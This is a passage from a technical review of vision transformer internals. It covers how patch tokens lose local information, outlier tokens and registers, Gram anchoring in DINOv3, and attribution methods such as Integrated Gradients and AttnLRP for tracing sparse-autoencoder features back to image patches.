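Separate normalization adds only 0.05% to the parameter count but produces about half of the total gain. The version with the most parameters isn't the best, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. Where the weights are separated matters more. With normalization separated throughout, also separating all the other weights in the first half of the layers gave a segmentation score of 65.7, while doing so in the second half gave 64.5, no better than the ordinary model. How early layers process patch tokens thus seems to affect the tokens' final quality, even though their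 similarity to the [CLS] token is usually measured late in the network.

CaiT, an earlier design, keeps the [CLS] token mostly separate from the patch tokens, which pass through the main layers without it. The [CLS] token then collects information from them in two final layers. When Marouani and colleagues trained CaiT with the DINOv2 method, it scored 43.5 on the segmentation dataset ADE20K, compared with 45.7 for the ordinary design. CaiT's patch tokens cannot copy from a [CLS] token in the main layers, so such copying is unlikely to be the main reason for poor patch tokens. They can still gather global information from each other. However, CaiT also classified images less accurately, so it may be a weaker design under this training method.

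Separate weights also helped a ViT-B trained only on labels with the DeiT-III method, raising its segmentation score on VOC from 48.9 to 50.7, but they gave no benefit in the larger ViT-L. In both sizes, segmentation performance peaked around the middle of training and then dropped sharply. Marouani and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of any loss on the patch tokens, but they did not test this by adding such a loss to DeiT-III.

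### Making attention more selective

Su accepts much of Shi and colleagues' diagnosis but disagrees that patch tokens should be as local as possible, because the early layers with higher Point-in-Box scores were much worse at segmentation. Joining the [CLS] token to each patch token largely made up for the decline in the last layers, which would not have happened if late patch tokens were just copies of the [CLS] token.

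Su therefore kept global attention but replaced softmax with a function called entmax-1.5, which can set weights to exactly zero:

$$\text{entmax}_{1.5}(z)_i=\left[\frac{z_i-\tau}{2}\right]_+^2$$

Here z_i is the attention score of token i, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero. τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1.

In the worked example with the floor token, the scores before division by √2 were 0 for the floor, 2 for the pills and 1 for the face. Softmax would turn these into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Entmax-1.5 gives 0, 0.83 and 0.17, so the floor token takes nothing from its own value and even more from the pills. Selective attention removes weak connections whether they are near or far, so it isn't necessarily local.

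Su trained four versions of a small DINO model on ImageNet for 200 epochs, including one with separate weights for the [CLS] token and the patches.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | VOC | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.50% | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Four registers | 70.03% | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Separate weights | 70.04% | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06% | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

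The last three columns give segmentation scores. Entmax-1.5 had the highest score on each dataset, with a gain of about six points on VOC but only one on Cityscapes. Depth estimates hardly changed. Su did not repeat the runs with different random starting weights, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Every token can still attend to every other, so the result suggests that indiscriminate mixing does more harm than long-range attention. Su interprets the improvement as a reduction in "semantic diffusion", the spread of global information into tokens whose local content doesn't justify it. The evidence for that interpretation is thin, consisting of the segmentation scores and some cleaner-looking pictures of the features. Point-in-Box scores for the entmax model would have been a more direct check.

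### Attention or the training objective

Image-level training alone doesn't cause the best match to fall in the background, since a ResNet trained on the same labels has a Point-in-Box score of 68.4%. Patch tokens can also become alike without global attention. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021) found that the average absolute cosine similarity between patch tokens rose with depth in Swin, which uses window attention, as well as in a 24-layer DeiT with global attention. It exceeded 0.7 after the DeiT's last layer but showed no obvious increase in a ResNet-50. Swin and ResNet-50 both classify from an average over positions, so average pooling by itself doesn't explain the difference between them.

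*Beyond Classification* (2026), a study of medical images, offers a theoretical reason why the two causes might reinforce each other. It analyses a single layer of simplified attention without softmax, followed by average pooling and a classifier. In this model, object patches vary a lot, while background patches are almost identical in every image. A nearly constant token is a good place to store information because whatever attention adds to it stands out. The paper argues that the model therefore easily learns to store information in background patches.

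The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the background is nearly constant, which suits medical scans better than street photographs. This assumption is also hard to reconcile with LaSt-ViT, whose selection rule assumes that background tokens vary more than foreground tokens. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns variation across images and the second concerns variation across a token's channels. But researchers don't yet agree on why models store global information in background tokens.

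Changes to the loss provide the cleanest evidence about the training objective, because they leave the architecture alone. *DINOv3* describes one that reversed the decline in segmentation during long training. After a million training steps, its developers added a loss called Gram anchoring:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\|X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\right\|^2$$

The rows of X_S are the current model's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, so X_S X_Sᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. X_G contains the tokens of an earlier version of the model, from before the decline. The loss pushes the current model toward the earlier pattern of similarities but leaves the tokens otherwise free to change. Results on dense prediction improved markedly within 10,000 steps. Using the model from step 100,000 or step 200,000 as the earlier version worked about equally well, but using the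 one from step 1,000,000 made the results worse.

Attention was global throughout, so global attention did not make the decline unavoidable. But Gram anchoring doesn't necessarily restore local information. Weng and colleagues tried it on models trained with DINO and iBOT, and tested how accurately the models matched a crop to the full image. In ViT-B, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1%, and to 40.8% when the first teacher came from a model trained without iBOT. In ViT-L, a first teacher trained without iBOT made the appearance of patches easier to recover from their tokens but lowered matching accuracy, so a loss that preserves relations between patches can improve one kind of local information while weakening another.

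No study here varies the range of attention and the training objective independently in the same model, so the results can't show how much each contributes. Hajimiri and colleagues came closest with LocAtViT, where a bonus for nearby patches and a training signal for the final patch tokens each improved segmentation on its own. Still, the objective appears to matter more for how useful late patch tokens are. Restricting attention to windows raised Point-in-Box by about 10 points but lowered accuracy by 8 points. Changing which patches form the summary raised Point-in-Box by 10 to 25 points with attention still global, and accuracy barely changed in the tests that varied K. Global attention lets distant information enter a token directly, but how much local content the token keeps depends largely on the training objective.

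## Patch tokens that store whole-image information in large pretrained models

Changing the training objective or the range of attention affects all patch tokens. In many large pretrained models, though, a few patch tokens lose much of their local content and hold information about the whole image instead. Anyone who reads features from single patches has to account for these tokens as well as the context that ordinary patch tokens contain.

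### Outlier tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patches, worked well with DINO but much worse with its successor, DINOv2. The [CLS] token's attention maps in DINOv2 also had isolated bright spots on empty background.

The patch tokens at these spots had norms (lengths) about ten times those of other patch tokens. In the giant DINOv2 model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, most norms were below 100. Darcet and colleagues set the cutoff for outliers in this model at 150. Tokens above it made up 2.37% of all patch tokens, which would be about six in an image of 256 patches.

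Darcet and colleagues also found outliers in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, which is trained on labels, but not in DINO. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. In the giant model, which has 40 layers, the outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of the training. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reproduces the main findings on the giant DINOv2 and describes models above 300 million parameters as prone to outliers. Size can't be the only cause, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have outliers even at the Base size, with about 86 million parameters. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce them.

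Outliers tend to appear in patches that add little information. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours after the patch embedding, before any attention, and found that the patches that later became outliers were very similar to their neighbours, as in areas of sky or bare wall. A model loses little by discarding the content of such a patch, because the patches around it contain nearly the same content. Outliers were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs usually show background.

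### What outlier tokens contain

To find out what information these tokens hold, Darcet and colleagues fitted linear models to single tokens from the giant DINOv2 model. One predicted the token's position in the image, another reconstructed pixels, and others classified the whole image from one randomly chosen token.

| Test | Ordinary patch token | Outlier token | [CLS] token |
|---|---|---|---|
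| Position predicted correctly | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

Outliers did worse than other patch tokens on both local tests, predicting position and reconstructing pixels, and better on every classification test. Their wrong position predictions were also further off, and their average distance from the correct position was more than six times as large. The pixel result is stronger than it looks, because plain patches should be the easiest to reconstruct.

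However, the linear models may have failed partly because outlier vectors are so long. About 98% of tokens are ordinary, and a decoder fitted mostly to them could be far off for a vector ten times as long, even if that vector contained the right information. Outliers also keep some information about their position. Random guessing on a 16 by 16 grid would be right only 0.4% of the time, although guessing is somewhat easier for outliers because they favour certain positions.

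Ordinary tokens are just as relevant to reading single patches, because they probably contain some context from the rest of the image too. A single ordinary token was enough to identify the ImageNet class in about two thirds of cases, and although some of these tokens lay on the object itself, many must have lain on background. This context seems coarse. It might be possible to tell from an ordinary token that the photograph shows an aeroplane, but rarely which model, whereas an outlier token is usually enough to identify the model.

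Outlier tokens can mislead someone who names SAE features from the patches where they are most active. Suppose a feature detects aeroplanes, and the model stores information about an aeroplane in the token for a patch of sky. The feature may then be most active on that patch, which would suggest the label "sky".

The length of outliers makes this more likely. Without rescaling, an SAE feature's activation grows with the length of the token. If we ignore bias terms, an ordinary token of length 50 that points exactly along a feature's direction gives an activation of 50, while an outlier of length 500 gives 100 with a cosine similarity of only 0.2. A list of the most active patches could therefore consist mostly of outliers, although they are a small fraction of all tokens.

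### Registers

Darcet and colleagues suggest that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store and process global information. If so, a model with somewhere else to store this information wouldn't need to use patch tokens. The team therefore added registers, extra tokens with a learned starting value and no position in the image. The registers pass through all layers with the other tokens, and the model discards them at the end. The Memory Transformer, an earlier language model, used similar tokens for translation.

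"Vision Transformers Need Registers" describes retraining three models with four registers each. The outliers disappeared from the patch tokens in all three, and in DINOv2 the high norms moved to the registers. A single register was enough to remove the bright spots from the attention maps.

| Model | Segmentation (ADE20K), without → with registers | Objects located by LOST (VOC 2007), without → with registers |
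|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7% → 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3% → 55.4% |

Adding registers greatly improved LOST's results in two models, because LOST compares all patches with each other and a few abnormal tokens can spoil the result. Segmentation changed much less, as we would expect if registers repair only about 2% of the tokens.

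Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors, which looked clean even without registers. The model's value matrix seems to remove the component that gives outlier tokens their large norms, so a token can attend strongly to an outlier without receiving that component.

One test compared how accurately a linear model could identify aircraft from a single token in DINOv2 models with and without registers. Accuracy was 73.3% using outlier tokens from the model without registers and 71.1% using a register from the model with them, so the register now stored the whole-image information that the outliers had held. Ordinary patch tokens gave 15.5% without registers and 14.5% with them.

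The second test measured local information in ordinary patch tokens. Without registers, the linear model predicted their position correctly 66.3% of the time, and the pixel reconstruction error was 15.9. With four registers, the figures were 65.8% and 16.0.

Registers thus move the storage of whole-image information out of the patch tokens but leave ordinary patch tokens almost unchanged, so these still contain whatever context they had before. This fits the view of Shi and colleagues that high norms are a symptom of a wider problem, not its cause.

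### The neurons behind outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced outliers to a few neurons in the MLPs. A neuron here is one number in the hidden layer between an MLP's two learned matrices. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, tested on 1,000 images, the largest token norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and the [CLS] token began to attend strongly to single patches right afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the outliers. In a large DINOv2 model with 24 layers, the jump came after the MLP in layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stood out.

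Jiang and colleagues call these "register neurons" and find them by averaging each neuron's activation over all outlier positions. To test whether these neurons cause outliers, the researchers chose a patch, gave each register neuron its highest activation there and set it to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and so did the [CLS] token's attention. By choosing several patches, they arranged outliers in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' high activations.

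An MLP processes each token separately, so it can't bring information about the whole image into an outlier token. The register neurons more likely mark a token as a place for storage, and attention then moves the information there.

The same method can move outliers out of the image altogether. Jiang and colleagues added an extra token of zeros to a trained model and moved the register neurons' activity there. They call this token a test-time register because it requires no retraining. To check what the token contained, they predicted the ImageNet class from single tokens of the large DINOv2 model.

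| Token | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6% |
| Patch at the centre | 73.3% |
| Outlier | 84.5% |
| Trained register | 83.1% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% |

A token that began with no content ended up as informative about the image as an outlier. The patch under an outlier therefore contributes little to the outlier's information about the image's class. The patch matters mainly because its plainness makes the register neurons activate there. An outlier's position may not be stable when the image shifts slightly.

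Test-time registers also brought most of the practical benefits of trained ones. In DINOv2, they raised the segmentation score on ADE20K from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. They also raised the share of objects that LOST located on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% with trained registers. Because test-time registers require no retraining, people who interpret an existing model can use them to remove its outliers before collecting activations.

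Simply switching off the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having outliers somewhere.

Jiang and colleagues also used outliers to hide parts of an image. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object leads the model to name the word instead of the object. These attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time on about 1,000 photographs. Moving outliers onto the patches with the text cut the rate to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text in the image itself (7.6%).

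This test supports the finding that outlier tokens lose their local content, and it doesn't depend on a linear decoder. The patches contained text, so they were not redundant, but the model largely stopped using what they showed. The test doesn't prove that the text was gone from those tokens, because information can remain in a token without affecting the output.

### Whether outlier tokens depend on the image

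Haoqi Wang, Tong Zhang and Mathieu Salzmann argued in *SINDER* (2024) that outliers don't store information about the image, because outliers from different images are almost identical by cosine similarity.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, confirmed the measurement but rejected the conclusion. In the giant DINOv2 model, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images just before the last layer, but a few very large components dominate that similarity.

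The tokens (100, 1) and (100, −1) from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. If a later step multiplies the first number by 0.01, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their similarity drops to zero. Layer normalization does something similar before attention. Lappe and Giese found that it greatly reduces the register's largest components. The keys and values are also linear functions of the token, so the model can learn weights that remove the large components and keep the rest.

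This shows that outliers could contain information about the image. The linear models of Darcet and colleagues show that they do, because the models could identify aircraft from outlier vectors, which would be impossible if those vectors were the same in every image.

But part of an outlier's role may be constant. Jiang and colleagues combined four trained registers into one token by keeping the largest value of each component. In the last attention layer, this token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to that of the original four. They suggest that registers may mainly hold large activations. Because cosine similarity gives more weight to large components, it could again understate the information in small ones.

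### The patch integration assumption

Many people use the [CLS] token's attention map to see which parts of an image a model relies on. Lappe and Giese call the idea behind this the patch integration assumption: the model's summary of an image is a weighted average of local patch features, and the attention weights show how much each patch contributes. In a model with registers, the last attention step gives the [CLS] token

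$$o_{\text{CLS}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_j v_j$$

where a is an attention weight and v a value vector. An attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. If the second sum is large, the map leaves out much of where the summary comes from.

Lappe and Giese examined four DINOv2 models with registers: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). In the last layer, on photographs from the COCO dataset, the [CLS] tokens of the two smaller models attended mainly to patches, while those of the two larger models attended more to registers. The giant model's attention varied a lot between images, and for some images its [CLS] token paid almost no attention to the patches.

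Attention weights alone don't measure influence, so another test restricted the [CLS] token in the last attention layer to using either only patches or only registers. The test used CKA to compare each restricted output with the normal one. In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly. This match became much worse as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the normal one.

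They then tested whether a classifier could still identify the image's class from the restricted outputs. They fitted it to the normal outputs, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and applied it to the restricted outputs of other images. In the two larger models, it did poorly on the outputs from patches.

Lappe and Giese conclude that these models don't extract the class information in their summaries from the patch features. This conclusion only covers what the last layer uses. The patch tokens could still contain class information that a classifier fitted to the normal outputs misses, because they may encode the class in different directions.

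### Clean attention maps

Registers make attention maps look much better by removing the bright spots on the background. In one example from the giant model, Lappe and Giese show a cleaned map that covers the object neatly. They used these attention weights to compute the output from the patches alone, then compared it with the layer's full output. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this extreme for every image.

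Patches can affect the total even when the similarity between their contribution and the total is near zero. Suppose the patches contribute (1, 0) and the registers contribute (−1, 3). The total, (0, 3), is at right angles to the patches' contribution only because the patches cancelled part of what the registers added. The example also shows that the total can't be inferred from the patches' contribution alone, which is all the attention map describes.

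Rescaling attention maps to the same maximum brightness can also hide how much attention went to the registers. If patches receive 90% of the attention in one image and 5% in another, with the same proportions among the patches, the two rescaled maps will be identical. Reporting the total attention weight on registers next to each map would reveal the difference, but it would not show which patches the registers took information from in earlier layers.

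Cleaner attention maps aren't always more accurate. Jiang and colleagues turned the maps into outlines of the main object and compared them with correct outlines. For DINOv2, trained registers raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 87.6% to 91.4% but lowered the mean overlap with the correct regions from 38.3 to 33.9.

The assumption fails even without registers, because the [CLS] token can retain information through its residual connection. Lappe and Giese studied this in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers, by comparing the length of the token's previous state with the length of the patches' contribution. In the three smaller models, both mattered. In the giant model, the previous state was much longer than the patches' contribution, and the [CLS] token had nearly reached its final state by the second-to-last layer. In the smaller models, it still changed sharply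 in the last layer.

CKA again showed that patches alone reproduce the summary poorly in the larger models. In the giant model, the last layer seems to make only small corrections to an almost complete summary.

Lappe and Giese suspect that large models have more capacity than their training task requires, so the models compute the whole-image summary early and store it in whichever tokens are available. They recommend building models without registers, and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, while preventing patch tokens from storing the summary instead. They leave open whether this would reduce performance. CaiT, which keeps the [CLS] token out of its main layers, performed somewhat worse than the ordinary design when Marouani and colleagues trained both with the DINOv2 method.

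These results don't show that the patch tokens of large models are less local. The giant model's patch tokens could describe their own patches perfectly even if the [CLS] token used no information from them in the last layer. The results matter more for experiments that suppress a feature and measure the change in output, because suppressing a feature in the last layer's patch tokens of a giant model might barely change the [CLS] summary, even if the same feature was important several layers earlier.

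### Patch features that decline without outliers

Registers didn't stop the patch tokens in DINOv3's largest model from becoming less useful for dense prediction during training, as described earlier. The model has 6.7 billion parameters and four registers. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, while its segmentation performance on VOC eventually fell below its level early in training. Patch norms stayed stable throughout, so *DINOv3* treats this decline as a separate problem from outlier tokens.

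The paper also reports a direct test of how much outliers affect segmentation, using versions of the largest model trained for 150,000 steps with different remedies. Without any remedy, outliers appeared in the sky and other plain areas, and the model scored 53.2 on ADE20K. Adding four registers removed the outliers, but the score was 53.0, so outliers did little harm to segmentation at that stage.

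The later decline looks more like a general change in the patch tokens, since maps of the patches most similar to a chosen one came to include many unrelated patches. *DINOv3* interprets the rising similarity between patch tokens and the [CLS] token as a sign that the patch tokens became less local. This similarity is weak evidence, especially in this model, because a few components of its tokens had extremely large values that were consistent across patches and images and grew during training. Unless these components are scaled down first, they make any two tokens look alike. They carried little useful information, since removing them after training barely changed the model's performance.

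Gram anchoring reversed much of the decline. This loss pulls the similarities between patches back toward those of an earlier version of the model. The developers improved it by running the earlier version on images at twice the resolution and then shrinking its feature map to the normal size, which gives the loss a smoother and more detailed target.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | Depth error (NYU) |
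|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Earlier version at normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Earlier version at double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Both rows with Gram anchoring use the model from step 200,000 as the earlier version. The gain of 5.4 points on ADE20K is far larger than any gain from registers in these studies, and accuracy hardly changed. The quick recovery described earlier suggests that the network's earlier layers still contained the necessary information and only its output had lost it.

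*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, applies the same remedy. Its developers trained it for another 20,000 steps, with the model from step 200,000 as the reference.

Gram anchoring preserves the pattern of similarities between patches within one view of an image. As Weng and colleagues point out, the loss doesn't require a patch's token to be consistent across views or to keep the patch's colours and textures recoverable. This may be why they found that Gram anchoring had mixed effects on local information.

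Most people who interpret DINOv3 use its smaller versions, which learned to imitate the largest one. The developers saw no inconsistent patch features when training these versions and didn't use Gram anchoring on them. Findings about the decline in the largest model may therefore not apply to the smaller ones.

### Better features before the last layer

The last layer isn't always the best source of patch features, even in a strong model. Bolya, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters to match images, and later videos, with captions (*Perception Encoder*, 2025). They then froze it and tested each layer's features on many tasks. Some middle layers rivalled DINOv2 at spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth, although the training did not require spatial information. In almost all cases, performance fell quickly toward the end of the network.

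The drop depended on how closely the task resembled the encoder's original training. Bolya and colleagues connected a language model to different layers of the 50-layer encoder and fine-tuned the encoder. For questions about text, charts and documents, the average score was 65.9 with layer 47 and 56.6 with layer 50. Captioning, which is closer to the original training task, scored slightly higher with the last layer, 116.7 compared with 115.7.

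Middle-layer features also worked best on some tasks for DINOv2 and for AIMv2, a model trained to produce captions. These tasks included answering questions about images for DINOv2, and tracking and detection for AIMv2. The decline in later layers is therefore not specific to training with image–caption pairs.

To find out what made the middle layers good, Bolya and colleagues used a smaller model to re-examine the changes they had made to the CLIP training method. Together, the changes improved object detection from the best layer by almost 10 points, but the last layer stopped improving after the first change. Larger batches and a different optimizer, which mainly help the model fit its training objective, didn't improve the best layer. The best layer also improved as model size increased, while the last layer stagnated.

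Bolya and colleagues suggest that the final layers, about six in the smaller model, act as a decoder that turns general features into the summary needed to match images with captions. This agrees with the training experiments, in which the objective strongly affected the final patch tokens. If so, this decoding would affect patch tokens generally, and removing a few outliers wouldn't reverse it.

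Storing global information in single tokens may also affect object detection. Increasing the image resolution in stages during training was one of the changes that improved detection most. Bolya and colleagues suggest that this stops the model from keeping global information in tokens at fixed places, because the grid of patches keeps changing. The improvement doesn't confirm this explanation, since training at several resolutions could help detection for other reasons.

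In the largest *DINOv3* model, the differences between late layers are smaller. Performance on geometric tasks (depth estimation, tracking and matching points between views) peaked around layer 32 of 40, but was only slightly lower in the last layer. Segmentation, which labels the object at each location, improved up to the last layer. The geometric tasks are probably the better guide to which layer to use for reading what is in a single patch, because a token can support good segmentation by using information from surrounding patches.

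## Tracing a feature's activation back to the pixels that cause it

To check a feature's label, such as "floor" or "despair", researchers have to trace the feature's activation back to the image, because measurements of a whole token can't show what one of its features depends on.

### How researchers name features

Lim and colleagues name the features of PatchSAE, their sparse autoencoder for CLIP, by first counting the patches in each image that activate a feature above a small threshold and collecting the images with the highest counts. They get a likely name from these reference images, then use activation maps to see the concept more clearly. One feature was active on the hen in two pictures with different styles and backgrounds, while features for "yellow" and "net" each appeared in only one of the pictures. Another feature detected the printed word "MILK".

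Simple statistics help show which features are worth naming. Label entropy, for example, measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over the ImageNet classes. It is 0 if all the activation comes from pictures of hens, and log 4, or about 1.39, if it comes equally from four classes. Features that were active often and strongly tended to be interpretable. Many features with rare, weak activations and high entropy were not, so not every feature can be named from the images that activate it most.

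Lim and colleagues also tested whether the features matter to the model. CLIP classified 68.25% of ImageNet images correctly without further training, and 64.82% when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. Switching off all features reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Switching off the few features most often active for a class clearly lowered accuracy, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect.

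Stevens and colleagues start from a patch instead. A user selects part of an image, such as a blue jay's wing, and the SAE lists the features most active there, along with other images that activate them strongly. Based on these images, the researchers named one feature "blue feathers". When they suppressed it, the model's prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a DINOv2 model trained to label every patch, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged.

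They also looked for counterexamples. A "Brazil" feature in CLIP was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on images of Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A DINOv2 feature also seemed to respond to Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps.

These examples suggest that feature names based on top images and patches are often useful, although Stevens and colleagues mostly present selected cases. Suppressing a feature doesn't show which pixels produced its activation. Suppressing the "sand" feature could have the same effect whether the model recognised sand from the sand itself or partly from the sea next to it.

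### From an activation to the patches behind it

Han and colleagues address this gap with a method they call Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). They trained a separate SAE on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-layer vision transformer with 14-pixel patches, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. For feature k in image I, they take the activation z_k at the token where it is highest and give every input patch p a score:

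$$\text{ERF}_k(I)=\{(p,\;A(p\mid z_k,I)) : p\in I\}$$

A is an attribution method, which assigns each patch a share of the responsibility for z_k. It works backward from the feature through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer's layers to the image. ERF stands for effective receptive field. Each ERF map here covers one feature in one image, while the gradient maps described earlier average over a token's components and over many images.

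CaFE works with any attribution method. Han and colleagues compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution to the activation by hiding many sets of patches.

### Integrated Gradients

A plain gradient can miss evidence when a feature has levelled off, as in the earlier example of pills that are already unmistakable. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by adding up gradients while the image fades in from a baseline x′, such as a black image. The attribution for pixel i is

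$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here f is the activation to be explained, and α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). The attributions of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Suppose a feature's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the pills fade in halfway, then stays at 1. The gradient at the full image is 0, but Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole fade. That gradient is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the method attributes the full activation of 1 to the pills.

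However, these attributions can't show whether a feature needs two things at once. We can compare two possible "despair" features, using p and q to measure how visible the pills and the frowning face are, from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Attribution to pills | Attribution to face | Activation with both | Activation without pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p × q (needs both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (p + q)/2 (either one adds half) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

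In the first row, the gradient for the pills equals the visibility of the face, which averages one half along the path. In the second row, the gradient is always one half. The attributions are therefore identical, but removing the pills switches off the first feature and only halves the second.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so a black object gets no attribution even if the feature depends on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the axioms don't remove the need to make these choices.

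### How AttnLRP passes relevance through attention

AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP treats the activation as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of the last step, then divides each share among the inputs of the step before, until it reaches the image. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive the shares from a linear approximation of each step:

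$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)}$$

R_j is the relevance that arrives at output j, and R_{i←j} is the part that goes to input i. When an output is a sum, each term receives relevance in proportion to its size. In the worked example, the floor token's first number after attention was 2.28, of which 2.00 came through the residual connection and 0.28 from attention. A feature that depends only on this number would send 2.00 of its relevance back to the floor token through the residual connection. Attention rollout can't make this distinction because it treats all of a token's features alike.

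Attention itself is harder, because its output multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the tokens. Applying the formula to both would hand out twice the relevance that arrived, so AttnLRP gives half to each. For one component of token i's attention output, o = Σ_j A_ij v_j, with relevance R:

$$R(v_j)=R(A_{ij})=\frac{A_{ij}\,v_j}{2\,o}\,R$$

The weights' half then goes back through the softmax to the attention scores s_ij:

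$$R(s_{ij})=s_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij})-A_{ij}\sum_k R(A_{ik})\Big)$$

Each score is a product of a query and a key, so its relevance again splits equally between the two. The floor token's second number was 1.44, and all of it came from attention. For a feature that reads this number, the rules give these results:

| Recipient | Through values | Through queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
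| Face | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Floor | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No token | – | – | 0.53 |

The pills receive the most relevance, as they should, and the floor receives a little through its query. The last row shows a constant that belongs to no token, which the approximation leaves because softmax isn't linear. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that such constants technically break the rule that relevance is conserved.

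In the MLPs, LRP passes relevance through the nonlinear function unchanged. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions of LRP for transformers left out the MLPs. AttnLRP needs about as much computation as a single backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients needs a backward pass at each of many points along the path.

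*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that LRP can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, a weakness Integrated Gradients avoids. An LRP map may therefore partly reflect the network's implementation. LRP relevance can also differ from the effect of leaving an input out, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) discusses.

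### The insertion test

Han and colleagues compared the methods with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. They summarised the result as the area under the activation curve (AUC).

In an image with four patches (floor, wall, pills and face), a feature might need both the pills and the face but be most active at the floor, then at the wall. Ranking patches by attribution puts the pills and face first, so the activations after each insertion are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. Ranking by activation puts the floor and wall first, so the activations are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25.

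In the experiment, attribution recovered activations faster than activation ranking across the layers, and AttnLRP did best. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for local features. Han and colleagues show these results as curves without AUC values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) describe the result more cautiously in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, writing that attribution "generally outperforms" activation ranking, with Integrated Gradients close behind AttnLRP.

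Attribution is calculated on an unchanged image, so it isn't an intervention by itself. The insertion test does change the image, which makes it better evidence that the highlighted patches matter, but it mainly tests whether they are *sufficient* to activate the feature. To test whether they are necessary, researchers would have to remove them from the full image. The 2026 paper calls insertion a proxy for sufficiency. It also renames the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and mostly describes the evidence as "attributional", where the earlier paper used "causal".

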